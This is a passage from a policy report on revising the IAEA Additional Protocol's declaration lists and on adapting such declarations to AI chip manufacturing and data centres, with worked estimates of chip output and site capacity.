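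Mayhew's second candidate is tritium extraction. Besides tritium's role in boosting, he notes that a reactor producing tritium can also produce plutonium, so a state could use tritium production as cover for plutonium production. Trade statistics offered little help, because tritium had no customs code of its own when he wrote. But many ordinary power reactors could make tritium, and declaring them all again would be pointless, so Mayhew would limit the entry to places that specialise in extracting tritium from heavy water or irradiated material.

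Alternatively, the Board could list the manufacture of lithium-6 targets, which reactors irradiate to make tritium. Natural lithium is about 7.5 per cent lithium-6, while tritium producers use lithium enriched to around 40 per cent, so the entry need not affect battery manufacturers. This seems more practical than listing every reactor that could produce tritium, but it would not cover tritium recovered from heavy water.

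The third candidate is the manufacture of breeding blankets, layers around a reactor core that absorb neutrons to produce useful materials. In a fission reactor, the blanket contains uranium or thorium, which the state already has to report. In a planned fusion reactor, it would contain lithium-6 and produce tritium for fuel. DEMO, a proposed demonstration fusion power plant, would need about 300 grams of tritium a day. Mayhew worries that a state could use fusion research as a cover for acquiring tritium for weapons.

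The proposal to list the manufacture of lithium blankets is the weakest of the three. These blankets contain no nuclear material, and the IAEA would mostly learn which laboratories work on fusion, which they usually publish anyway. The case for listing would be stronger for blankets in a working fusion reactor, whose neutrons could make plutonium if somebody replaced some of the lithium with uranium.

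### Other candidates, including one to remove

Several other suggestions concern reactors, reprocessing and the definitions of items already on the lists. Mayhew made some of them and a conference panel added more, as summarised in *Considerations of the Model Additional Protocol Annexes* (Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues, 2023).

| Possible change | Reason | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Add electrorefiners for spent fuel | Newer reprocessing methods separate the fuel with electric current | Gold and silver refiners use similar equipment |
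| Add 3D printing of specialised nuclear parts | A firm could make the parts without conventional machine tools | Printing a listed product already counts as manufacturing it |
| Add components for small modular reactors | New designs may use parts and fuels that the lists omit | The designs differ, and many are unfinished |
| Revise the rotor-tube diameters | A tube narrower than 75 millimetres or wider than 400 falls outside the definition | The IAEA would need a technical reason for the new limits |
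| Remove nuclear-grade graphite | It is much easier to obtain than in 1997 | A state can still use it in a reactor that makes plutonium |

Mayhew proposed adding electrorefiners to the export list, but a matching entry in Annex I would also make sense. Annex II concentrates on the usual reprocessing method, which uses acid and solvents. An electrorefining plant would still need hot cells, but it might not need tanks for plutonium solutions. Its electrorefiners would need features such as a heat shield and corrosion-resistant vessels, which could help officials distinguish them from the equipment jewellers use.

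Because many Annex I activities depend on Annex II definitions, the Board could change what a state must declare about its factories without changing the list of fifteen activities. It could revise the rotor-tube diameters, for example, or the exemption for "zero energy" reactors, which the drafters defined by how little plutonium they can make. A reactor that runs on thorium makes uranium-233 instead, so on a literal reading even a large one might qualify as "zero energy". A firm that made its control rods would then have nothing to declare. Mayhew sees no good reason to keep the exemption.

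Removing graphite from the list would please governments that complain about the reporting burden, but it would also delete the entries for large producers like Ruritania's Specialty Metals Co. Setting a minimum quantity, as Annex I already does for zirconium tubes, would exempt small producers while still requiring declarations from any producer large enough to supply a reactor.

### The suppliers' list keeps changing

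Annex II began as a copy of the Trigger List of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. They agree to export the listed items only if the buyer accepts safeguards. Committee 24 adopted the mid-1990s version with little debate, to avoid negotiating a new list. Since then, the Nuclear Suppliers Group has made at least ten additions to its list that are not in Annex II, according to Sevini and colleagues.

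| Year | Added to the suppliers' list |
|---|---|
| 1997 | Reactor internals, heat exchangers, neutron detectors, complete systems for upgrading heavy water |
| 2000 | Systems for turning uranium dioxide into uranium tetrachloride |
| 2007 | Special shut-off and control valves for enrichment plants |
| 2013 | External thermal shields, neutron measurement systems for reprocessing, stations for solidifying or liquefying uranium hexafluoride, ammonia converters for heavy-water plants |

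The addition from 2000 is notable because uranium tetrachloride is the feed material for electromagnetic separators, which Iraq built in secret. A country in the suppliers' group has to control exports of equipment for making uranium tetrachloride, but the Protocol does not require it to tell the IAEA about those exports.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group generally updates its lists after its annual meeting and sends the combined changes to the IAEA every three years for official publication. The IAEA published the group's decisions from 2023, 2024 and 2025 on 21 April 2026, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026). The Zangger Committee, an older group that interprets the NPT's export rule, has also revised its trigger list many times.

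These groups can change their lists more easily partly because the changes do not automatically bind anyone. *Export controls* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) explains that the Zangger Committee's understandings have no status in international law and that each member adopts them unilaterally. An amendment under Article 16.b would create a legal duty for well over a hundred states within four months, so a government has more reason to resist it at the start.

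The IAEA could have linked its list to the suppliers' Trigger List from the beginning. When the secretariat proposed the voluntary reporting scheme in 1993, it expected states to use the Trigger List "as amended from time to time". The Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, did not belong to the suppliers' group and did not want to endorse its work. At the Group of 77's request, the Board made clear that it would have to approve any later changes. This was a reasonable demand, but it meant that the IAEA's list would fall behind the suppliers' list unless somebody proposed an update.

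Copying the latest Trigger List into Annex II would still be fairly easy, since exporting governments already know which items they license. Updating Annex I would be harder. The suppliers' group controls exports, not domestic production, so there is no ready-made list of manufacturing activities to copy.

### The committee that agreed on nothing

The IAEA came closest to reviewing the annexes in Committee 25, which the Board created in 2005 to find ways to strengthen safeguards. In 2006 the secretariat advised the committee that a review would be useful. It suggested that the committee recommend a working group under Article 16.b and consider adding activities to reflect new technology and complete the IAEA's picture of each state. The committee met six times during its two-year mandate but did not agree on any recommendations. According to Mayhew, this was because the committee was a political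 exercise from the outset.

We can learn little from this about whether Article 16.b works, because Committee 25 never asked the Board to use it. However, states and the secretariat seem to have become more cautious since then. Goodman and Stern write that states have come to see the simplified procedure as a significant hurdle, partly because so much time has passed. Sevini and colleagues report that the secretariat and the member states would each prefer the other to act first.

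Some resistance also comes from a fear that governments would have to change the legal instruments they use to apply the Protocol. Fears of having to renegotiate the Protocol itself are exaggerated, since the drafters wrote Article 16 to prevent that. Concern about domestic law is more reasonable, because a government whose regulations name the fifteen activities would have to revise those regulations, train officials and find a new group of companies.

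A longer list could also discourage states that have not yet joined the protocol. About a quarter of the states with comprehensive agreements had no protocol in 2023, including a couple with substantial nuclear industries. A few extra entries would probably not determine whether a state joins, but they would give a reluctant government another objection.

### Making progress without an amendment

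A state can already follow the chair's 1997 advice and declare tritium, beryllium or anything else voluntarily, as Ruritania does with its beryllium. But a state that omits a voluntary entry has broken no rule, so the IAEA cannot infer much from the omission, and a government hiding a tritium plant is unlikely to declare it voluntarily.

Goodman and Stern suggest reviving the voluntary reporting scheme of 1993. The Board can update the scheme's list without an Article 16.b working group, and did so in December 1994 and March 1996. States willing to report exports of newer equipment could start at once, and their experience might persuade others to accept a formal amendment. There is a precedent for moving from voluntary to required reporting. Some states' reluctance in 1992 led to a voluntary scheme, and after 1997 export reporting became a legal duty for states with protocols.

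However, although thirty-five states and the European Union had committed to the scheme by 2022, few had sent reports, apparently because the Protocol had made most of the reports redundant. The scheme would also do little for Annex I, because its equipment part covers trade and not manufacturing. A state could report every centrifuge valve it exported without reporting the valves it made for domestic use.

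Goodman and Stern also want the secretariat to explain what effect each change would have. National support programmes, through which member states give the IAEA technical help, could examine what the old Trigger List misses. An estimate of the burden would be especially useful, and it should be possible because the United States already has one, of six and a half hours a year per respondent. If an entry for bellows brought in a hypothetical ten more American firms, together they would spend about 65 hours a year on it. Governments could weigh that against what the IAEA would learn.

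The panel summarised by Sevini and colleagues would start with informal talks between the secretariat and a few countries that hold the relevant technology, then gradually include others. The Board would set up the formal working group only near the end, once support was widespread. Meanwhile, sympathetic governments could raise the subject in their statements to the Board. The panel was more wary of raising it in the General Conference's annual safeguards resolution, because states might then reopen other parts of a carefully negotiated text.

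Starting with a small group would avoid some of the trouble Committee 25 had, but it could confirm the suspicion that exporting countries write the rules for everyone else. The Group of 77 raised a similar concern in 1993, so it would be wise to include some developing countries from the start.

Mayhew recommends reviewing the list regularly, whether or not the reviews lead to changes. Otherwise, he warns, the amendment procedure could go unused for so long that using it would itself be a political act. A first review could consider a modest addition, such as the enrichment-plant valves that the suppliers added in 2007, and leave tritium for later.

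## Declaring the manufacture of AI chips

No treaty yet obliges a state to report that it makes AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Several researchers have proposed such a duty, and many of them borrow from nuclear inspection. The chip industry looks promising for this in one respect, because only a handful of companies can carry out the hardest steps in making an advanced chip, while dozens of countries have uranium they could mine.

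A negotiator could draft an Annex I for chips in the same way as the original, by listing the production steps and applying Hooper's test of whether each is a necessary, sufficient or only suggestive sign.

### From the lithography machine to the server

Chipmakers build circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch or add material following that pattern. The plant, or fab, repeats this for dozens of layers. Workers then cut the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. Logic dies do the chip's arithmetic, and stacks of memory dies, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), supply the data. In advanced packaging, a plant mounts logic dies and HBM side by side on a shared base. A server builder then installs the finished chips in a computer.

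Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe how few firms control most of these steps.

| Activity | Main firms in 2026 | Necessary for AI chips? | Sufficient to show AI chip production? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | ASML alone | Not strictly | No |
| Fabricating advanced logic dies | TSMC makes almost all | Yes | Only if inspectors can identify the die |
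| Making HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | For most designs | Nearly |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC dominates | For chips with HBM | Nearly |
| Assembling servers | Many | No, the chip is already finished | No |

Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines, which print the finest patterns. But a fab can use the same machine to make phone processors. A fab can also make AI chips without an EUV machine. The Chinese firm SMIC has made Huawei's by exposing each layer several times on an older machine, which is slower and wastes more dies.

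Every AI chip needs a logic die, but a fab that can make such dies may be making laptop processors instead. Inspectors could learn more from the die itself. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, they could recognise current AI chips by their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices and their large amount of high-bandwidth memory.

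High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the chip industry's closest equivalent to a centrifuge rotor tube, because most of it goes into AI chips and most AI chips cannot work without it. A few designs, such as those of Groq and Cerebras, keep their memory on the logic die, so an entry for HBM would not cover them.

Packaging corresponds to centrifuge assembly, and it is the step that turns the product into a countable chip. If negotiators could agree on only two entries, packaging and HBM would be the best choices.

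A list of AI chip manufacturers would leave out Nvidia, which designs most AI chips but manufactures none. Nvidia knows how many chips it ordered, received and sold, so a government filling in the declaration would probably want to contact it first.

### Silicon and other supplies

A chip plant uses very little silicon, the obvious counterpart to uranium ore. A standard 300-millimetre wafer contains about 128 grams, so a plant that processes 10,000 wafers a month needs about 1.3 tonnes a month. The world produces more than a million tonnes of purified silicon a year, mostly for solar panels.

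Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list raw materials as something an agency could track, but doubt that they are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) mentions restricting access to silicon wafers, which are closer to the finished chip. But the world's fabs process several million 300-millimetre wafers a month, and a blank wafer for an AI chip looks the same as one for a phone chip.

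*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a register that would include more specialised supplies, such as process gases, light-sensitive coatings and photomasks. Photomasks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern, are the most informative of these because each set belongs to one chip design. A fab that buys a set for an AI die is at least preparing to make it. However, one set can print thousands of wafers, so the order shows what the fab intends to make but not how much. A uranium mine's declaration, by contrast, gives a quantity but not what the uranium will be used for.

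### Scale of operations at a chip plant

The unit used to declare a chip plant's scale of operations depends on the manufacturing step it performs. A fab counts wafers, a memory maker counts HBM stacks, and a packaging plant counts finished chips. A fab's entry would therefore need to give the type of die, the number of wafers processed, the number of candidate dies on each wafer, and the yield, which is the share of dies that work.

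Suppose a fab processes 10,000 wafers a month with 60 candidate dies on each, which is realistic for dies close to the largest size that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. The fab then makes 600,000 candidate dies a month. If each finished chip has two dies, as Nvidia's Blackwell chips do, the output depends on the yield as follows.

| Yield | Good dies a month | Chips a month |
|---|---|---|
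| 60% | 360,000 | 180,000 |
| 70% | 420,000 | 210,000 |

An analyst who knows the exact number of wafers, but the yield only to within this range, cannot account for 30,000 chips a month. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. One month's unaccounted-for chips could fill about three data centres of that size, or a larger number of smaller ones that satellites might miss.

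A wider range may be realistic for a new product, because yields usually start low and improve over the first months. Companies also switch off the broken sections of some faulty dies and sell them as a cheaper model. A die that fails as one product can therefore pass as another, so the declaration would have to specify which dies it counts.

Capacity is even harder to define. The spare capacity of Ruritania's centrifuge workshop is idle machinery, but a busy fab would have to make extra AI chips mostly by displacing other customers' orders. A fab that makes 10,000 AI wafers and 90,000 phone wafers a month could switch some of its phone lines to AI chips within a few months. It would still need HBM and packaging for the extra dies, so the packaging plant's capacity is probably a better guide to how many AI chips a country could produce.

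### Records that would narrow the estimate

The most direct evidence of how many good dies a fab makes is the wafer test. Before anyone saws the wafer, a machine probes each die and records on a map whether it works. Inspectors can count the good dies on these maps without estimating the yield. Invoices are less helpful, because fabs usually charge by the wafer. Electricity use does not help, since a faulty die takes as much power to make as a good one.

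A dishonest company could alter the maps, but inspectors could check them against the sticky film that holds the dies after sawing. A machine picks the good dies off the film and leaves the rest, so a 60 per cent yield would leave 36 gaps on each film and a 70 per cent yield would leave 42. If the company had to keep the films for a few weeks, inspectors could count the gaps on a random sample.

HBM deliveries provide a check that the fab does not control. If each chip uses eight stacks, as Blackwell chips do, the plant would need 1.44 million stacks a month to make 180,000 chips, or 1.68 million to make 210,000. If the memory makers' records, adjusted for inventory, show that the plant used 1.5 million stacks, give or take 1 per cent, it made about 187,500 chips, give or take 1,875. This narrows the range of possible output from 30,000 chips to 3,750.

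This uses the same reasoning as counting centrifuge end caps and has a similar weakness. A chip that fails after packaging wastes all eight of its stacks, so a packaging plant could report good chips as failures, and inspectors would have to see the scrap. But to hide 30,000 chips a month, the company would have to get 240,000 stacks from a secret source or falsely record that many as scrap, and either would be difficult to keep up for long.

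### What published proposals would require

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes one possible system in detail. Each state would declare the location, technical specifications and identifying numbers of its most advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them. If a declared fab under-reported its output, instruments on the machines, purchase records and checks on everything leaving the plant could reveal this. Inspectors would look for hidden machines by comparing the building with its declared design. To find a secret fab, governments would use satellites and other intelligence, equipment suppliers' sales records, and inspections of suspicious sites.

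Baker discusses the Additional Protocol directly, including how it lets the IAEA visit uranium mines without keeping full accounts of their output. But the system he describes for fabs is much stricter than an Annex I declaration. It includes instruments on production machines, which are closer to the 2015 Iran deal, and permanent checks at the factory gate, which come from US-Soviet missile treaties. He presents the system as evidence that methods with nuclear precedents could work, not as a policy recommendation.

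Most of the other proposals refer to nuclear inspection more generally. Scher and Thiergart cite nuclear weapons treaties as a precedent for close monitoring. They would register the main production facilities, document each transfer along the supply chain, and send inspectors to check that fabs have the capacity they claim. They estimate that fewer than 20 fabs make the most advanced AI chips. An agency could easily visit all of them every year, so the Protocol's rule against systematic checking would be hard to justify for chip fabs.

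*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* compares its proposed registry to IAEA safeguards and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Chipmakers would report their production volumes, technical specifications and sales, and log every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof record. The paper's register of regulated items is the closest published equivalent to Annex I for chips, but it mostly lists equipment and supplies, which makes it more like the export list in Annex II.

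The draft treaty on superintelligence would monitor production from fabrication to assembly, but it leaves the definitions to an annex that nobody has written. The history of Annex I suggests that much of the negotiation may be over those definitions.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined eight proposals for international agreements and found that six would track chip production but only three would inspect fabs. They consider secret production a small risk for now, because a fab that can make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build covertly. If they are right, an agency would have much less reason to worry about undeclared fabs than the IAEA has about undeclared centrifuge workshops. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which also uses the IAEA as a reference point, rates inspections of fabs and data centres as possible with current methods but labour-intensive.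 The labour required is a serious objection to inspecting data centres, but a weak one to inspecting fabs because there are only 20 of them.

Many of these proposals would try to count every chip, as the IAEA tries to account for every kilogram of enriched uranium. This is reasonable once a chip has left the packaging plant with a serial number. Before then, an agency has only wafers and yields to work with, so it would be better for the manufacturer to declare the scale of its operations, as the Additional Protocol requires for Annex I activities.

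### Ordinary customers and chips already sold

Unlike rotor tubes, nearly all AI chips go to companies for ordinary commercial work, so an agency that learned a fab was making 200,000 a month could conclude only that its business was doing well. The IAEA can ask whether 20 new centrifuges fit Ruritania's pilot enrichment plant, but no country has a declared AI programme from which the agency could estimate how many chips it should need. The agency would have to compare production with declarations from the data centres that install the chips.

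Many chips change hands several times before reaching their destination. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain that some customers buy directly from Nvidia, while others buy from server builders such as Dell and Super Micro or through distributors, which usually sell to smaller resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that following the paperwork for every chip would not be feasible, and recommend checking random samples instead.

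A production declaration would also miss the chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to a specific company. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes about 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. The 4.5 million untraced chips are more than twelve times the annual uncertainty in the wafer example, so the existing stock is the bigger gap for now. It should matter less over time because AI chips become outdated within several years, whereas hidden uranium keeps its value indefinitely.

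Companies would object to revealing their yields, which show competitors how much each chip costs to make. A manufacturer such as TSMC also works for rival customers, and declaring its output by product could expose those customers' sales plans. The agency could reduce the problem by asking for the number of good dies instead of the yield, and by keeping the figures confidential. Baker quotes an IAEA report that found no substantiated case of the agency disclosing secret safeguards information. That is encouraging, but a chip agency would hold data that investors and competitors would pay a great deal for.

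Governments may object too. Baker notes that large uranium producers opposed safeguards on mining, and that states generally worried most about inspection of the steps they led in. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan would have similar reasons to resist. Taiwan also could not easily join a treaty, because most governments do not recognise it as a state. One precedent for working around this is the agreement, involving the United States, under which the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities.

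Finally, Baker sees no obvious counterpart for AI to environmental sampling, the method that found enriched uranium on swabs from Iran's workshops. If a company removed its AI wafers before a visit, inspectors would have to rely on records and staff.

### How quickly a definition ages

Any declaration would need a definition of an AI chip, and American export controls show how hard it is to keep that definition up to date. The US Commerce Department scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800.

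| Date | Change in the American rules | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on chips that score at least 4,800 and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more | Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, with links of 400 gigabytes a second |
| October 2023 | The link speed no longer matters, and a lower tier of controls starts at a score of 2,400, or less for small, dense chips | Nvidia sold China the H20, which scores about 2,370 |
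| December 2024 | Controls on HBM sold separately | Chinese chipmakers needed another source |
| April 2025 | A licence requirement for the H20, because of its memory and link speeds | Nvidia stopped shipping it for several months |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for China for chips that score below 21,000 | Nvidia could apply to sell the H200 |

The United States changed its rules four times in a little over three years, while the Protocol's annexes have stayed the same since 1997. Some of the changes reflect politics more than technology. The January 2026 rule, for example, followed a decision to allow more sales to China. But a company designed the A800 and the H20 to fall just outside a technical list, which is the kind of failure the list's drafters should fear most.

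Thresholds can also be too broad. The 2023 limits covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card for computer games. Scher and Thiergart warn that the problem could grow if developers learn to combine large numbers of gaming cards for AI training.

A definition based on how the chip is built might last longer. "A processor packaged with high-bandwidth memory (HBM)" would have covered the A800, H800, H20 and H200 without revision, and left out the RTX 4090. It would miss designs without HBM, so it would still need regular review. Companies would also have less reason to design around a declaration requirement than an export ban, because they could still sell the chip after filing some paperwork.

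### Chip-tracking rules at the end of 2026

The main rules on tracking AI chips are US export rules. Companies must state the quantity and the end user in licence applications and export records. As Avellar and Grunewald point out, these records show how many chips a customer has received over time, not how many it has now. Only the operators of specially approved data centres abroad must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. A licence does not prove delivery either. RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,868 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, but it is unclear how many arrived.

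Congress is close to adding more export controls. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes three measures in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. The Chip Security Act targets smuggling, the AI Overwatch Act gives Congress more control over exports of advanced chips, and the Match Act would require American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Support grew in November after reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) notes that Megaspeed already faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to keep all three measures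 in the final bill. Congress had not yet passed it.

Two other measures had made less progress. In May the Senate passed a bill that would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected from illegal chip exporters, but the House still had to vote on it, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. In March the administration was drafting a rule that would require buyers of 200,000 or more chips to let American export officers into the places where the chips are installed, according to Gamereactor's *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips*, which relied on a Reuters report.

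The Chip Security Act comes closest to a tracking system. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The mechanism, which could be software, hardware or "periodic on-site audits", would show whether someone has illegally diverted the chips. Rehman objects that the owner could prepare for periodic audits by moving chips in or out, and that random visits would work better. The text does not appear to rule out random visits, so the audits' value would depend largely on how the department applied it. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

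One possible way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a signal from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) argues that smugglers could defeat location checks by routing the signals through other networks, but with this method a detour adds delay and can only make the chip seem farther away. However, Scher and Thiergart point out that a smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could have another device answer in its place. Hoefer is also right that a chip's location does not show who is using it.

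The method cannot find a chip that is switched off in a warehouse, so inspectors would still have to visit. Inspectors can be fooled too. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald report that the alleged scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for machines that had already gone. They advise inspectors to check that the equipment works.

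## Declaring data centres building by building

Inspectors have to know which building a chip is in before they can check that it works. Nearly all advanced AI chips go into data centres, and a government could declare these much as it declares nuclear sites, by drawing a boundary around each one and describing every building inside. No state yet makes such declarations to an international agency, but several proposals would require them.

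### Where the site ends

A nuclear site includes the nearby installations that provide or use services essential to the nuclear work. At a data centre, the essential services are mostly electricity, cooling and network connections. The national authority would draw the site boundary, probably on a plan from the operator. The site would include the halls that hold the computers, the substation, the batteries and backup generators, the chillers and cooling towers, and the building where the fibre-optic cables enter. It should also include any workshop or store for spare chips, because a technician can quickly put a stored chip back into a server.

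Power plants are harder to classify. A public power station that also supplies a town is not part of the data centre, but some operators build their own plants. For example, xAI has used gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, to supply its Colossus 2 data centre, across the state line in Memphis, Tennessee. An analyst who looked only at the grid connection in Memphis would underestimate how many chips the site could run. A sensible rule would be to include any generator that mainly serves the data centre, even if it stands outside the fence.

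*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2025 draft treaty, would also have states try to keep AI chips apart from unrelated computers, because mixing them makes it harder to check what the AI chips are doing. Its commentary acknowledges that data centres often mix them today and that separating them might not be worth the trouble.

### Leased halls and linked campuses

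In many data centres, a landlord supplies the building, power and cooling, a tenant owns the computers, and the tenant's customers rent computing time over the internet. The landlord knows how much electricity each hall uses but may never have seen the chips. The tenant knows which chips are installed but often not what the customers are computing. The authority would therefore need building and power figures from the landlord and chip figures from the tenant, and could then compare the two.

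As with nuclear sites, a hall should stay inside the boundary when its owner or tenant changes. The entry also needs to be more specific than "leased data hall", because a tenant could replace a bank's servers with AI chips over a few weeks and that description would still be accurate.

Even a full entry would not identify the tenant's remote customers. In November 2026 the United States restricted Chinese organisations' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Officials need the tenant's customer records to enforce a rule like that.

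Network links raise a different problem because they let chips in separate places work on the same training run. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had linked data centres in Wisconsin and Georgia for this purpose. The draft treaty treats chips as one networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together over any network.

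The threshold of 25 gigabits a second was chosen because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. But data centres commonly have much faster external links, so most of a cloud company's sites worldwide could count as one cluster if the definition is read literally. This does little harm when the definition is used only to decide whether a cluster is big enough to regulate, but it would make a site declaration useless. It would be better to declare each campus separately, state the capacity of the links between campuses, and say whether chips at different campuses ever train a model together.

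### A model entry

The entries below describe an invented campus in Ruritania. A real declaration would also include a map and give the manufacturer's model name instead of "type X".

| Building | Floor area (square metres) | Power | AI chips | Operator and general use | Managed access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hall A | 20,000 | 60 MW for computers | 30,000, type X | Lakeside Compute. Trains and runs its own AI models | Cabling between racks |
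| 2. Hall B | 14,000 | 40 MW for computers | 20,000, type X | Cumulus Cloud, a tenant. Rents chips to customers | Screens and labels that identify customers |
| 3. Hall C | 5,000 | 5 MW for computers | None | A bank, as tenant. Ordinary servers | Whole hall |
| 4. Network building | 400 | Under 1 MW | None | Lakeside Compute. Fibre links, including one to its Hilltop campus | Routing equipment |
| 5. Cooling plant | 3,500 | 20 MW | None | Landlord. Cools all three halls | None |
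| 6. Substation and batteries | 4,000 | Supplies 60 MW | None | Landlord. Connects the site to the grid | None |
| 7. Gas turbines, 2 km north | 6,000 | Supplies 80 MW | None | Landlord. Serve only this site | None |
| 8. Workshop and store | 900 | Under 1 MW | 1,200, type X, not in service | Lakeside Compute. Repairs and spares | None |

By comparing these entries, an analyst can see that the site can obtain 140 MW, while its computers and cooling plant need about 125 MW. The other 15 MW may be a reserve in case a turbine fails, but it could also run about 6,000 more chips and their cooling.

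The floor area is a much weaker guide to how many chips a hall holds. If the 30,000 chips in Hall A sit in racks of 72, as many of Nvidia's recent ones do, they fit into about 417 racks. These might take up a tenth of the hall, so it could hold several times as many chips if the operator could power and cool them.

The bank's request for managed access is too broad. Five megawatts would run about 2,500 AI chips, and an inspector cannot confirm that Hall C has none without entering it. The bank could turn off its screens and let the inspector choose a few racks to open.

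Suppose next year's update raises the power in Hall B from 40 to 50 MW but leaves the number of chips at 20,000. Cumulus Cloud may have replaced its chips with a newer model that uses more electricity, in which case it should also have changed the declared chip type. Or it may have installed about 5,000 more chips and forgotten to declare them. The authority should ask the company about the discrepancy before sending the declaration on.

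### From power to chips

An analyst who does not trust the declared number of chips can estimate it from the power supply:

number of chips = power for computers ÷ power per installed chip

The power per installed chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the rest of the server, such as ordinary processors, memory, fans and network equipment. If each chip needs 2 kW in total, Halls A and B, which together have 100 MW for AI computing, can run 100,000 kW ÷ 2 kW = 50,000 chips, which agrees with the declaration.

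The 2 kW figure is an assumption. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which came out in 2022, uses up to about 10 kW, or 1.3 kW per chip. A rack with 72 of the later Blackwell chips uses about 120 kW, or 1.7 kW per chip, and newer models use more. The last column of the table shows the result if the analyst knows only that the whole site uses 100 MW and assumes that 20 MW goes to cooling and other overheads.

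| Power per installed chip | Chips, if computers use 100 MW | Chips, if the whole site uses 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 kW | 66,667 | 53,333 |
| 2 kW | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| 2.5 kW | 40,000 | 32,000 |

The first estimate falls by almost 27,000 chips, more than half of the central figure, if the assumed power per chip rises from 1.5 to 2.5 kW. An analyst who also confused the two kinds of power could be wrong by a factor of two. Knowing the chip type narrows the range considerably. If the true figure is between 1.9 and 2.1 kW, the site has between about 47,600 and 52,600 chips. The 5,000 chips still in doubt would be enough for a substantial AI project.

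The type of chip also determines how much computing a given number can do. A Blackwell chip performs roughly two and a half times as many operations a second as an H100, so 50,000 of them have the computing power of about 125,000 H100s. This is why the draft treaty measures clusters in "H100-equivalents" rather than chips.

The estimate is the maximum number of chips the site can run at full power, so it leaves out any that are switched off, such as the 1,200 in the workshop. A site may also have fewer chips than its power supply allows because the operator hasn't finished filling it. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest measuring the energy a data centre actually uses and estimating its computation from that. They acknowledge that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

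### What operators already report

The European Union has the most developed reporting scheme, although its purpose is to save energy. Under the 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation, operators must report every year on data centres whose computers have an installed power demand of at least 500 kW. The first reports were due in September 2024. Since 2025 the deadline has been 15 May, the same as the Additional Protocol's.

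Operators report the data centre's location, owner, operator, floor area, installed computer power, and energy and water use. They do not have to report the number or type of AI chips. The EU publishes only combined figures, and data centres that exclusively serve defence or civil protection are exempt. Assuming 2 kW per chip, the 500 kW threshold corresponds to 250 chips, which is low enough to include almost any serious AI data centre. But only about a third of the data centres that should have reported in the first round appear to have done so.

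The United States briefly came closer to a chip declaration. An executive order of October 2023 required companies to report the location and total computing power of any very large cluster. The initial threshold was 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at the draft treaty's precision. The chips also had to be in a single data centre, so a company could have avoided reporting by linking two campuses of 60,000 H100s each. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and no general federal duty to declare clusters seems to have replaced it by late 2026.

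Some states collect information for their electricity grids. A 2025 Texas law, for example, requires new users that want at least 75 MW to disclose details such as their backup generators. That is enough power for 30,000 chips, if each chip uses 2 kW and a fifth of the power goes to overheads. But Texas collects this information to find out whether its grid will cope, and the law doesn't require users to disclose what computers they have.

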